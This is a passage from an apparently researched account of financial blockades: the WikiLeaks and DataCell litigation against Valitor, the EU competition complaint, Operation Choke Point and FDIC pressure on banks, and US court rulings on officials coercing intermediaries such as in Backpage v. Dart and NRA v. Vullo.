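In June 2011, DataCell found another payment company, Valitor (formerly Visa Iceland), which acted as an acquiring bank for both networks. Valitor signed a contract with DataCell, then tested, certified and opened a payment gateway, the online service that passes a donor's card details to the acquirer. On 8 July, as donations began to arrive, Valitor closed the gateway without notice, according to *Wikileaks collectors' request denied* (Daðason, 2015), an article on the Icelandic news site Vísir. Hrafnsson said the gateway had worked for a few hours, and that the small sum it collected was held in escrow and reached WikiLeaks much later. WikiLeaks complained that Valitor had offered no plausible explanation, Finextra reported.

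DataCell sued for breach of contract. In July 2012 the Reykjavík District Court ruled in its favour and ordered Valitor to resume the payments within two weeks or pay 800,000 krónur a day. Hrafnsson called the ruling "a small but very important step" in The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa*, and said lawsuits were continuing in Denmark and Belgium.

Valitor appealed and lost. On 24 April 2013 the Supreme Court of Iceland gave it 15 days to open the gateway or face the same daily penalty, about $6,800 a day or nearly $2.5 million over a year. The court held that Valitor's refusal "shall be considered baseless", as quoted in American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. Valitor complied, and WikiLeaks could again take card donations, according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court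 Ruling*.

The court gave three reasons, according to *Valitor ordered to process WikiLeaks donations* (2013) in the trade magazine The Green Sheet. Valitor had known when it signed the contract that the gateway was for WikiLeaks donations. It had no evidence for its claim that accepting them would be illegal, and the court saw no reason to treat them differently from other card payments.

Contract law helped DataCell by narrowing the dispute. DataCell had to show that Valitor had promised a service and withdrawn it without a valid excuse. It did not have to prove that American politicians had caused the withdrawal, that WikiLeaks served the public, or that card companies must accept every lawful customer. Valitor had to justify the withdrawal, and a vague sense that WikiLeaks was in legal trouble was not sufficient justification.

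But this remedy protects only a customer who already has a contract. Valitor signed six months after the networks had cut off WikiLeaks, knowing what the gateway was for. If it had refused, DataCell would have had no contract to enforce. A cautious acquiring bank could respond to the case by turning away controversial customers at the start, or by writing contracts it can end at any time. The order also bound only Valitor, so other payment companies could wait for courts in their own countries to rule.

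DataCell and Sunshine Press Productions next sought damages. In January 2015 they asked the Reykjanes District Court to declare Valitor bankrupt over an unpaid claim of 10.3 billion krónur including interest, while also suing for 8.1 billion. Valitor's lawyer warned the opposing lawyer that he would be personally liable for any loss the bankruptcy claim caused, according to Vísir's *Bankruptcy claims upsets operations at Valitor* (2015). The court rejected the bankruptcy claim on 3 February. Valitor had called it farcical, pointing out that the accounts of both companies showed no income for several years. Hrafnsson replied that this was because the donations had arrived so late.

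On 24 April 2019, six years to the day after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Reykjavík District Court ordered Valitor to pay the two companies 1.2 billion krónur in damages, or roughly $10 million at the 2013 exchange rate. Arion Bank, Valitor's owner, announced the award in a notice to investors, *Based on the conclusion of the District Court in a case against Valitor* (2019). Two weeks later, Arion Bank (2019) reported net earnings of 1.0 billion krónur for the quarter. After tax, the award reduced Arion's results by 600 million krónur. When Landsbankinn sold Arion its stake in Valitor in 2014, it had agreed to bear part of any damages.

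Valitor's board had not yet decided whether to appeal when Arion published the notice. Valitor did pay damages to both companies. The *Valitor* chapter of Arion Bank's 2019 annual report lists the damages among the year's large one-off expenses.

### The complaint to the European Commission

The lawsuit in Iceland could not cover Visa or Mastercard, because DataCell's contract was with Valitor. DataCell therefore complained about the networks to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. It filed the complaint on 14 July 2011, six days after Valitor closed the gateway, according to European Sources Online's *Brussels urged to act on WikiLeaks cash curb* (2011).

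The 17-page complaint accused Visa Europe and Mastercard Europe of five violations, according to NDTV's *WikiLeaks says complaint against Visa, Mastercard sent to EU*. It relied on Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty, Finextra's *WikiLeaks files anti-trust complaint against Visa and MasterCard* reported. Article 101 prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 prohibits them from abusing a dominant position in a market.

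DataCell put Visa's share of the European card market at 67.6% and Mastercard's at 27.7%, a combined 95.3%, according to Computerwoche's *MasterCard, Visa face EU complaint over WikiLeaks donations*. It argued that the two were jointly dominant, and that by refusing its payments they discriminated between customers and put it at a disadvantage against competitors. It also said that a payment company had told it that Visa and Mastercard had prohibited others from working with DataCell. If this is true, DataCell had little chance of finding a willing bank, and Valitor may have been under orders too. iTnews' *DataCell files complaint on payment shutdown* likewise reported that Visa had ordered the termination of DataCell's service.

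In November 2012 the Commission took the preliminary view that the complaint did not merit further investigation. A spokesman said it was "unlikely that any infringement of EU competition rules could be established" (NDTV, *Card firms' block on WikiLeaks did not break rules*), but the Commission would consider new information from DataCell before making a final decision. The following spring, WikiLeaks said the Commission was still considering whether to open a formal investigation.

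The complaint's weakness was probably the kind of harm it described. Competition law protects rivalry between businesses, and a dominant company may refuse a customer if the refusal doesn't damage that rivalry. Visa and Mastercard did not publish leaks or host websites, so they gained no obvious advantage over a competitor by cutting off WikiLeaks. DataCell lost business to other hosting companies, but customers could still choose among many hosts. The harm to a publisher and its donors may have been much more serious, but competition law is poorly suited to measuring it.

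On 19 November 2012, about a week before the Commission gave its view, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission for a rule to stop card companies from refusing payments to companies and non-governmental organisations, according to EDRi's *Iceland’s Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks* (2013). The resolution did not bind the Commission, and card companies could still lawfully refuse such payments.

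Accountability was therefore slow and limited. WikiLeaks waited almost two and a half years for card payments to resume, and six more for damages. Only Valitor, at the end of the payment chain, had to justify its decision to a court that could overrule it. Even the flawed anti-counterfeiting agreement of 2011 required a written complaint with evidence and promised the seller a review.

### What the cutoff cost, and the ways round it

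Assange said the cutoff had cost WikiLeaks 95% of its revenue. News reports often repeat the figure, but it comes from WikiLeaks, which was raising money and preparing lawsuits at the time. Its dollar estimates were also inconsistent. Computerworld's *Credit card blockade WikiLeaks donations likely legal, EU says*, which covered the Commission's view of November 2012, reported that WikiLeaks claimed losses of more than $50 million. A few months later, WikiLeaks claimed less than half that amount.

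| Date | Whose figure | Loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | WikiLeaks | $15 million | Finextra |
| November 2012 | WikiLeaks | More than $50 million | Computerworld |
| April 2013 | WikiLeaks | More than $20 million | Finextra |
| July 2013 | DataCell and WikiLeaks, in their lawsuit | 9 billion krónur (about €57 million) | WL Central |
| January 2015 | The plaintiffs' own expert | 1–8 billion krónur | Vísir |
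| April 2019 | Reykjavík District Court | 1.2 billion krónur awarded | Arion Bank |

The 95% figure could be accurate and still exaggerate the effect of the cutoff. WikiLeaks was at its most famous in December 2010, when the cables were front-page news, and donations would probably have fallen as attention faded. Comparing later donations with that month's would attribute the whole decline to the payment companies. A fair estimate would depend on what donors would have given in 2011 and 2012 if they could still have used their cards.

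The court's award is the most useful figure because neither side chose it. It is close to the bottom of the range calculated by the plaintiffs' expert, Sigurjón Th. Árnason, a former chief executive of Landsbankinn, and about 15% of the 8.1 billion krónur the plaintiffs sought in 2015. But it compensates only two companies for one broken contract. It excludes losses from PayPal's cutoff and from the seven months before Valitor closed its gateway, for which Valitor was not liable.

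Donors still had other ways to give. Buckingham pointed out that cheques and cash avoided the card networks, but they were inconvenient for small gifts from abroad. WikiLeaks also took donations in Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send online without a bank or card network. Bridy argues that such currencies let merchants and customers work around payment cutoffs in general. No company between the donor and WikiLeaks could refuse a Bitcoin transfer, but in 2011 few people owned bitcoins or knew how to buy them.

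Donors could also give through an intermediary foundation, which took card payments and passed the money on to WikiLeaks. The donor's bank and the card network processed an ordinary payment to a charity, so a block on WikiLeaks or DataCell did not stop it.

Valitor's lawyer relied on these alternatives in 2013, when he argued that DataCell and WikiLeaks had lost nothing because people had always had other ways to donate. The award of 2019 is hard to reconcile with that claim. If total revenue fell by 95%, as WikiLeaks said, then Bitcoin, foundations, cheques and all other sources together brought in at most a twentieth of the earlier amount. The actual loss could have been much smaller, but the alternatives do not seem to have replaced most of the money. In October 2011 WikiLeaks suspended publishing to concentrate on fighting the cutoff, which it probably would not have done if its donors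 had simply switched to another method.

Unlike someone buying a cheap copy of a program, WikiLeaks supporters had strong reasons to put up with inconvenience, but many apparently didn't. The foundations also depended on the payment system they were helping donors avoid, so a foundation's card processor could have dropped it as quickly as Teller and Korta dropped DataCell.

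## Operation Choke Point, 2013–2019

Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme against consumer fraud, left thousands of pages of memos and emails for later reviewers, whereas the public evidence of official pressure on WikiLeaks' payment companies is thin. The department's lawyers investigated banks that gave fraudulent sellers access to consumers' accounts. Critics said the real aim was to drive out payday lenders, gun shops and other lawful businesses. Over the same period, examiners at a separate agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), pressed some banks to stop processing payments for payday lenders. Public debate often treated the two efforts as one.

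### The theory and the subpoenas

Lawyers in the Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch proposed the programme in November 2012. Like the sellers of fake pills, fraudsters needed a bank to collect their money. An early memo, quoted in Media Matters' *“No Evidence” To Support Conservative Media's Claim* (2015), described a strategy of "choking fraudsters' access to the banking system". The lawyers expected banks to be sensitive to the risk of a federal investigation and to scrutinise their customers immediately, so a few investigations could change the behaviour of many banks.

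Most of the payments in question were direct debits, which don't use the card networks. A borrower gives an online lender her bank account number. The lender passes it to a payment processor, whose bank sends a debit through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network for transfers between US bank accounts. Her bank pays, but it can return the debit if the account is empty or if she says she never authorised the payment. Nationally, an average of 1.38% of debits were returned, according to *DOJ’s “Operation Choke Point” Targets Banks’ Indirect Relationships with Payday Lenders*, a post by the credit union trade group NAFCU.

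Investigators treated a much higher rate as a warning sign, because people dispute debits they never agreed to. But a high rate does not prove fraud, because debits also fail when accounts are empty. The accounts of payday lenders' customers are often empty, and these lenders make small, unsecured loans to be repaid from the borrower's next pay cheque.

The department relied on the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which Congress passed after many savings banks failed. Section 951 lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for mail or wire fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution". It also lets the department subpoena documents and testimony without a judge's approval. Between February and August 2013 the department issued 60 of these subpoenas, 20 of them to banks that the FDIC supervised, according to *The FDIC's Role in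 Operation Choke Point* (2015), by the FDIC Office of Inspector General.

Whether the law allowed this depended largely on the word "affecting". In *The Department of Justice’s “Operation Choke Point”* (2014), the staff of the House Oversight Committee, then under Republican control, quoted an internal memo in which the department's lawyers conceded that Congress had not designed the section mainly for consumer fraud and that the banks under investigation had "not suffered any actual losses". The lawyers argued that serving a fraudulent merchant affects a bank by exposing it to risk. The committee's staff replied that Congress had meant to protect banks from fraud, and that the department was instead forcing them to act as police.

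The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by department lawyers, later concluded that the act did support the investigations, according to American Banker's *Choke Point Lawyers Treated Lenders Properly*. The department has a reasonable argument, since Congress wrote "affecting" rather than "defrauding". But if any risk counts as an effect, the section covers almost every bank with a dishonest customer.

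### Four Oaks Bank

The department filed its first case in January 2014, against Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina. The bank had $820 million in assets, according to American Banker's *Judge OKs Settlement Between Justice Department, Four Oaks Bank*. Baker Donelson's *First Enforcement Action of “Operation Choke Point”* (2014) explains that the bank had given a Texas payment processor direct access to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which clears ACH debits.

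Through that access, the processor sent more than 9.8 million debits worth over $2.4 billion. It paid Four Oaks more than $850,000 in gross fees, according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The debits therefore averaged about $245, and the bank earned less than nine cents on each. About 97% of the processor's merchants were online payday lenders, which often charged annual interest rates of 400% to 1,800%.

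The department alleged that Four Oaks knew something was wrong. Delery (2014), who headed the department's Civil Division and had received the programme's status reports, testified to Congress that consumers' banks had sent Four Oaks hundreds of notices of unauthorised debits, each under penalty of perjury. The Department of Justice said that more than a dozen merchants had return rates above 30%, and one exceeded 70%. WRAL's *Four Oaks Bank agrees to $1M fine to settle DOJ suit* reports that the Arkansas attorney general's office had also warned the bank about payday loans to people in Arkansas, where they are illegal. The processor's other clients allegedly included the operator of a pyramid scheme that moved $60 million through the bank.

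Four Oaks settled without admitting any of this. It paid a $1 million penalty and forfeited $200,000, a total of about 1.4 times the gross fees it had earned. It also agreed not to work with any processor that had recently served online payday lenders with return rates above set limits. The bank told the court that a long dispute would cause "financial hardship", according to American Banker's *Justice Department Turns Up Heat in Online Lending Probe*. An industry lawyer told American Banker that the department could extract a settlement from almost any bank with a weakness on the merits.

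Payment companies objected to the whole approach. Jason Oxman, who ran their trade association, argued in Roll Call's *Choking Off Fraud* that nobody would hold a phone company liable for a threat made over its lines. The comparison fits a bank that knows nothing about a fraud better than it fits Four Oaks, if Four Oaks really did ignore hundreds of sworn notices.

The later cases had similar facts. The department accused CommerceWest Bank in California of ignoring return rates above 50% and thousands of consumer complaints, according to American Banker's *After Hiatus, Operation Choke Point Kicks Back into Gear*. Another bank agreed to pay $1.225 million in March 2015. Two of its corporate officials were part-owners of the payment processor, and one of them had dismissed the compliance chief's warnings, according to the complaint summarised by Goodwin (2015). Lauren Saunders of the National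 Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, said the department had not gone after legal businesses in either the Four Oaks or the CommerceWest case.

By July 2015 the Justice Department had sued only three banks and had told most of those it subpoenaed that their reviews were over. Critics worried more about what the other banks did to avoid a lawsuit.

### The FDIC's list and the word of an examiner

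The FDIC, which insures deposits, supervised 4,138 banks at the end of 2014, most of them small. In the summer of 2011, before Operation Choke Point existed, its journal for bankers published an article on payment processors. The article listed 30 kinds of merchant associated with "high-risk" activity. The list included Ponzi schemes, "racist materials" and cable box descramblers alongside lawful trades such as coin dealing, dating services, firearms, fireworks, tobacco, pornography and payday loans.

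Most of the list followed the payment industry's own practice. The Inspector General's auditors compared it with the policies of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Amazon, eBay and Google, and found that every category except coin dealers and government grants was restricted or flagged by at least one of them. Unlike those companies, however, the FDIC could penalise the banks that read its list. The Justice Department also attached FDIC guidance to many of its subpoenas, and a footnote in that guidance gave a shorter list of risky merchants. The department's lawyers said they only wanted to explain the risks of payment processors, but a banker who received the footnote with a subpoena could easily have taken it as a list of customers to drop.

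Examiners could also influence banks without publishing anything. FDIC staff called this "moral suasion", which the agency's policies did not define. In one example from the audit, an examiner in the Chicago region noticed in October 2012 that a bank had an unusually high volume of returned debits, nearly all from one payday lender. Examiners visited the bank in December and found reasonable controls against fraud, though they recommended improvements.

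In February 2013 an FDIC supervisor nevertheless told the bank's executives that the relationship might be unacceptable, mainly because of reputation risk. His best evidence was the lender's "F" grade from the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that rates companies. The regional office then wrote to the board that activities related to payday lending were generally unacceptable for an insured bank. The bank hired a consultant, who found no significant financial, legal or reputation risk, and the state's banking department had no objection to the lender. In June the bank gave in anyway. The next day the supervisor wrote in an email that "from a legal perspective we don’t have much of a position, if any".

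Reputation risk, the risk that a customer's bad name harms the bank, suited this kind of pressure. A formal order to stop an unsafe practice requires evidence and legal review, and the bank can contest it, whereas a warning about reputation requires only a prediction that people will think badly of the bank, which is hard to disprove. The supervisor's own opinion may even matter most. In 2014, an examiner in the Atlanta region warned that serving a lender would bring "close regulatory scrutiny", which gives a bank a reason to drop the customer whether or not the public cares. US regulators have since moved to drop reputation risk from supervision.

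The FDIC used harsher methods against banks that offered tax refund anticipation loans, which advance customers their expected refunds. These loans weren't on the 2011 list. When three banks refused to stop offering them, the agency sent about 400 examiners to 250 tax preparers in 36 states over two days, looking for evidence against one of the banks. An official told the same bank that it could not bid for failing banks unless it agreed to give up the loans. An FDIC lawyer told another bank's board that the agency would bring its "full force" to bear on the bank. Examiners had found violations at two of the three banks, but had identified no control weaknesses in the third bank's programme before telling it to leave the business. All three had stopped by April 2012. The Inspector General later called this an "aggressive and unprecedented" use of supervisory powers, according to the ABA Banking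 Journal.

The risk of abuse was therefore considerable, whatever one thinks of these loans. Officials who can privately discourage banks from serving one lawful trade can do the same to another after an election. Glenn Reynolds, a columnist quoted by the committee's staff, warned that abortion clinics and environmental groups might be vulnerable under another administration.

### Why a bank drops the whole trade

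A bank can have reason to drop all its payday lenders even if it thinks most are honest. Suppose it has ten as customers, earns $5,000 a year from each, and thinks nine are honest but doesn't know which. A federal inquiry would cost it $1.5 million in lawyers, staff time and penalties, and keeping the lenders raises the chance of an inquiry by four percentage points a year. That is an expected cost of $60,000 a year, more than the $50,000 the lenders bring in. If investigating each lender thoroughly costs $7,000 a year, the bank would lose money even on the honest ones, so closing all ten accounts is the cheapest choice.

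The figures are invented, but bankers described the same problem to the FDIC's auditors. Executives at seven of the 19 banks interviewed said the controls the agency expected for payment processors were impractical, particularly for small community banks. One compared the monitoring to detective work. Executives at another bank said they would never do business with such processors because of the regulatory burden and pressure. Mastercard's fines give acquiring banks a similar reason to drop sellers they are unsure about. In both cases the bank saves money and the honest customer bears most of the loss.

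Better evidence about individual merchants would not always have solved the problem. The Chicago bank had its consultant's report and still stopped processing the lender's payments, because its supervisor objected to the lender's line of business itself.

In a status report of September 2013, Justice Department lawyers wrote that many banks had stopped processing payments for online payday lenders after receiving subpoenas, and called this "a significant accomplishment". They recognised that some of the lenders might be legitimate but did not think this should change their plans. They wrote that legitimate lenders could present enough information to convince the banks. As with the anti-counterfeiting agreement of 2011, sellers had to prove their innocence to companies that had little reason to consider their case.

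Frank Keating, the head of the American Bankers Association, thought the department was avoiding its burden of proof. He wrote that it claimed to have enough evidence of fraud for a bank to close a merchant's account, but apparently not enough to prosecute the merchant. The department could answer that prosecuting merchants one at a time lets the next fraudster use the same bank and processor. That is a good reason to sue a bank that ignores fraud, but it doesn't explain why lawful lenders should be harmed by the deterrent.

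### What the reviews found

Three official reviews reached different conclusions, partly because they examined different evidence.

| Reviewer | What the reviewers examined | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| House Oversight Committee staff, May 2014 | 853 pages of Justice Department memos, emails and presentations, plus letters closing accounts | The department targeted payday lenders and forced banks to drop lawful businesses |
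| Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, July 2015 | Thousands of pages of documents, the subpoenas, emails and written responses | Its lawyers committed no misconduct and did not improperly target lawful businesses |
| FDIC Office of Inspector General, September 2015 | A sample of 23 banks, internal emails, and interviews with 106 current and former FDIC staff and executives at 19 banks | The FDIC had an inconsequential role in the programme, but pressed some banks over payday lending |

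The committee's staff had strong evidence that the department was more interested in payday lending than it admitted. Payday lending was the only financial service that an early status report mentioned as a target. In August 2013 the head of the Consumer Protection Branch wrote that "getting the message out" about the department's interest in online payday lenders was important. In October officials discussed settlement terms that would ban banks from dealing with payday lenders, debt relief companies and credit repair companies. The known restriction on Four Oaks was narrower because it depended on return rates.

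The Office of Professional Responsibility conceded part of this, finding that memos "at times seemed to disparage payday lending practices" and that staff were "clearly pleased" by the programme's effect on the industry, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. But it also found that neither the programme's design nor its early work focused specifically on online payday lenders, JD Supra reported. Relatively few subpoenas concerned them, and those rested on facts suggesting mass-market fraud. The office is part of the department it was investigating, so its findings call for caution, but it examined the subpoenas as well as what officials wrote about them.

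These findings are compatible. The department seems to have chosen its targets because it suspected fraud, and then welcomed it when banks withdrew from a trade its lawyers disliked. The two sides also meant different things by "lawful". The committee's staff called payday lending indisputably lawful, but whether a loan is legal depends on the state where the borrower lives. An online lender could be licensed in one state and break the law whenever it lent to someone in Arkansas.

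The reviewers disagreed more sharply about the FDIC. The House Oversight Committee reported in December 2014, in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’*, that FDIC policymakers had discussed how to make sure bankers would see the agency's list and "get the message". The Inspector General later found that two staff lawyers had spent a total of about 50 hours on the programme, and no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks.

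The FDIC later hired the law firm Davis Polk to re-examine the question. Its lead lawyer's report, *Review of the FDIC Supervisory Approach Toward Banks Servicing “High-Risk List” Merchants* (Wainstein, 2020), concluded that the auditors had meant only that they had found no sign that examiners used the list to choose which banks to pressure. That finding left open whether examiners pressured banks on other grounds, as the Chicago supervisor had.

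Wainstein also doubted that the audit had found every case. The auditors had searched more than 423,000 emails with Outlook's ordinary search function, and examiners kept few records of their conversations with banks, where most moral suasion probably took place. The Chicago regional director said that a senior official had told regional directors to make banks that facilitated payday lending submit a plan for leaving the business. The official denied it, and the auditors did not try to determine who was right. Wainstein's own review was also limited, because the Inspector General's office withheld most of the audit documents he requested.

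The case for legitimacy is strongest where the Justice Department sued banks that had received specific, documented warnings of fraud. The FDIC had broad legal authority over banks, and its auditors thought its general approach fell within that authority. But Wainstein observed that the auditors cited no legal analysis for that conclusion. The Chicago supervisor had himself doubted that he could legally force the bank to act.

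### How many accounts closed

Nobody has a reliable count of the lawful businesses that lost accounts because of either agency. Banks rarely explained the closures fully, and the FDIC kept no central record of its letters to banks about processing debits.

Some closures are well documented. The committee's staff quoted letters that four banks sent to payday lenders and money service businesses between December 2013 and March 2014. Bank of America cited "current regulatory trends", and Hancock Bank cited the "heightened scrutiny" its regulators required. Bank of Hawaii blamed rising costs, and Fifth Third said the industry was outside its risk tolerance. The staff claimed that the banks had explicitly attributed these closures to Operation Choke Point, but none of the quoted passages mentions it. Deloitte also surveyed members of a trade group for check cashers and payday lenders, on the group's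 behalf. They reported that 14 of their 61 banking relationships had ended since November 2013, but they had an obvious interest in the dispute, and some banks might have left for commercial reasons.

The evidence of pressure on banks is weaker for other trades. In April 2014 BankUnited closed the account of Top Gun, a firearms training and supply business in Miami, and wrote to the owner that his line of business didn't fit the industries it worked with. The letter did not mention a regulator. None of the bankers the FDIC's auditors interviewed reported pressure to drop an existing customer in a listed trade other than payday lending. Media Matters reported that the Justice Department's internal review also found no proof that the programme had targeted gun sellers.

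But banks can react to indirect pressure. Among the 18 banks whose executives had read the 2011 article, executives at four took it to mean that the FDIC discouraged them from serving the listed merchants. If bankers elsewhere read it the same way, some lawful merchants could have lost accounts even though no examiner had mentioned them.

### The end of the programme and the settlement of 2019

The FDIC began to retreat before the Justice Department did. In July 2014 it removed the lists of merchants from its article and guidance. In January 2015 it told banks to judge customers individually instead of refusing whole categories. From then on, FDIC staff who wanted a bank to close a deposit account had to say so in writing, get a regional director's approval, and give a reason beyond reputation risk. The agency reported no such requests in the first half of 2015. This is encouraging, but a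 count of written requests would not include closures that an examiner suggested informally, in violation of the rule. The auditors noted that the policy did not explicitly cover products other than deposit accounts.

By mid-2015 the Office of Professional Responsibility was writing about Operation Choke Point in the past tense, according to American Banker's *The Choking Continues After Choke Point*. The Justice Department formally declared the operation over on 17 August 2017, under a new administration.

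In June 2014 the payday lender Advance America and a trade association sued the FDIC and other bank regulators, claiming that the regulators had violated the companies' constitutional rights and the law on how agencies make rules. In September 2015 a federal judge allowed the case to continue, The Green Sheet reported.

The FDIC settled in May 2019. According to Wainstein, the agency acknowledged that some of its staff had not followed its policies when dealing with payday lenders, published a summary of those policies, and promised to train examiners further. The lenders had waited almost five years for this acknowledgement. The commitments bound only the FDIC, so they gave a lender no right to get its account back from a bank that had closed it.

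## Courts on government pressure and government orders, 2015–2026

The payday lenders' lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no court issued a final ruling on when pressure on a bank becomes unlawful. Courts have gone further when officials tried to silence someone, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from suppressing protected speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*.

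A Rhode Island commission on young people's morals sent book distributors notices listing titles it found objectionable. The notices asked for cooperation and mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to ban books or punish anyone, but a distributor stopped circulating the listed titles because it feared court action. The publishers sued and won, although the commission had pressured the distributor rather than them. The Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional "system of informal censorship".

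Officials may still criticise a business and urge others to avoid it. They may warn a company that it is breaking the law, if they are genuinely trying to help it comply. They may not threaten to use the state's power against one company to silence another.

### A sheriff's letter to Visa and Mastercard

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to cut off the money behind the adult section of Backpage, a classified ads website. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, the trial judge, Tharp (2015), found that most of the ads in that section were for prostitution, some of it involving children. Dart's officers had answered Backpage ads in more than 800 sting operations since 2009 and made arrests every time. But federal law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post, so Dart looked for another way to stop the ads.

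In May 2015 Dart's staff proposed approaching the card companies and mentioning the companies' own legal exposure, including to money-laundering prosecutions and "hefty fines". On 29 June Dart wrote to the chief executives and directors of Visa and Mastercard, with copies to major investors. He asked them to "cease and desist" from allowing their cards to pay for ads on sites like Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering statute and asked them to name a contact within a week.

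The companies acted within two days. By midday on 30 June Mastercard had told Dart's office that an acquiring bank had dropped Backpage, and the site's other Mastercard acquirers soon did the same. Dart's staff then told Visa that it was the last holdout and that they would say so at a press conference on 1 July. Visa's US company did not control the relationship with Backpage's banks, so it asked Visa Europe, then a separate company, to contact them. On the morning of the press conference Visa announced that the banks had suspended service.

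The cutoff applied to every ad on Backpage, including ads for jobs and rental homes. American Express had shown that a narrower cutoff was possible by stopping payments only for adult ads in April, without hearing from Dart.

One bank asked Visa whether it could reinstate Backpage or whether Visa was instructing it to stay away because of "compelling evidence", and Tharp found that a bank had asked Mastercard a similar question. These banks held the contracts with Backpage but evidently thought they needed the networks' permission to honour them.

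Backpage made its ads free, and the number of ads rose. It also promoted Bitcoin and sold advertising credits by post. Dart asked the FBI and postal inspectors to look into the credits, while his staff kept testing cards on the site and reporting any that worked.

### Two judges on the same emails

In August 2015 Tharp refused to order Dart to stop. He narrowly accepted that the companies could reasonably have read the letter as a threat of investigation or prosecution. But in his view Backpage also had to prove that the threat had caused the cutoff. The companies might instead have acted because Dart had embarrassed them, which Dart was entitled to do.

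The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision on 30 November. Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, compared Dart's method to killing a person by cutting off his oxygen instead of shooting him. Dart had already sued Craigslist, a similar website, and lost. He then pressured Backpage's payment companies without having to prove that Backpage was breaking the law.

Posner relied on the wording of the letter, which came from the sheriff's office and hinted that the card companies were accomplices to crime. He also relied on later messages. Dart's communications director gave Visa "fair warning" of the press conference and offered to celebrate its change of direction if it cut ties that night. One Visa employee wrote to another that the director's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". A Visa executive swore that the company had never felt threatened, but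 Posner thought an executive would be expected to say that.

The companies had known for years what Backpage advertised, and private citizens had complained to them without result. Posner asked why they had waited until the sheriff intervened if they objected to the ads on principle. He thought Tharp's approach would let officials safely coerce any company by adding moral criticism to a threat, because the company would always claim that the criticism had persuaded it.

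Money helps explain why two such large companies gave in to a county sheriff. One investigation could easily have cost Visa and Mastercard more than they earned from Backpage. Backpage's revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, while the two networks together had net revenue of more than $22 billion. If customers had paid for every ad by card and the networks had kept 1% of each payment, they would have earned $1.35 million from Backpage, or about 0.006% of their revenue.

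Posner's claim that Dart's letter caused the cutoff was stronger for Visa than for Mastercard. Mastercard had been discussing Backpage since March, and an executive had raised bad press with Bank Frick, an acquiring bank in Liechtenstein. On 23 June, six days before the letter, the bank told Mastercard that it would close Backpage's account at the end of July. Posner called the causality "obvious" without discussing this evidence. The letter probably turned one bank's planned closure into an immediate cutoff by all the banks. But the legal result did not depend on whether the letter caused the cutoff, because Posner held that a court can forbid an official's threat even if the company ignores it.

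The appeals court ordered Dart and his staff to take no action, "formal or informal", to coerce or threaten companies into denying Backpage financial services. Dart also had to send the order to Visa and Mastercard. But the order didn't require either company to resume serving Backpage, and neither appears to have done so. Tharp had already written that nobody knew whether the companies would return if they learned that Dart had acted unlawfully.

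Federal authorities seized Backpage in April 2018. Prosecutors charged its executives with money laundering and facilitating prostitution, and its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty. Sheriff Dart had been right about much of what the site sold, but the prosecutors had to put their evidence before a court and he did not.

### The National Rifle Association and its insurers

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, accused her of using that position to punish it for its views. The NRA never proved its allegations at trial, but the Court had to assume they were true because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue.

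The NRA broke New York law by offering its members insurance that covered some intentional crimes committed with a gun, and by promoting the policies without a licence. Vullo began investigating in October 2017. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Less than two weeks later, according to the complaint, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook violations in other policies if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. Several other organisations, including the New York State Bar Association, allegedly offered similar insurance.

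That April, Vullo sent letters to banks and insurers encouraging them to review any ties with the NRA and consider "reputational risks", which FDIC supervisors had also cited against payday lenders. The insurance broker Lockton had already dropped the NRA. Its chairman had allegedly phoned the NRA in distress to say the company feared losing its licence. Lockton and two insurers later admitted violations, paid fines of $1.3 million to $7 million each, and agreed not to offer NRA-endorsed insurance even if it was lawful.

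All nine justices held that the NRA could sue. In the opinion, published by FindLaw (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been considering four factors, which she treated as useful guides:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company;
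- whether the company perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

No single factor decides a case. An official can coerce with a favour as well as a threat, and Sotomayor agreed with the US government that "comply and I'll look the other way" is no better than "comply or I'll prosecute". She also explained that officials go after intermediaries because an intermediary usually cares less about the message than the speaker does, and so is less willing to anger a regulator. The same reasoning applies to payment companies.

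Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but warned that coercing a company does not by itself violate anyone's freedom of speech. Regulators coerce companies whenever they enforce the law. She wrote that a court must also ask how the coercion affected speech, and that an insurance policy, unlike a book or billboard, isn't speech. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* criticizes the decision for leaving the limits on officials unclear. An official who wants to apply as much pressure as the law allows still has only a list of considerations to go by.

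The NRA's victory brought it no damages because the Second Circuit granted Vullo qualified immunity in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025). Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The earlier cases had mostly concerned companies that carried someone's message, such as a book distributor or a billboard owner, whereas the NRA's insurers carried no message. The judges also observed that they had got the constitutional question wrong in 2022, so they could hardly expect Vullo to have known the answer in 2018.

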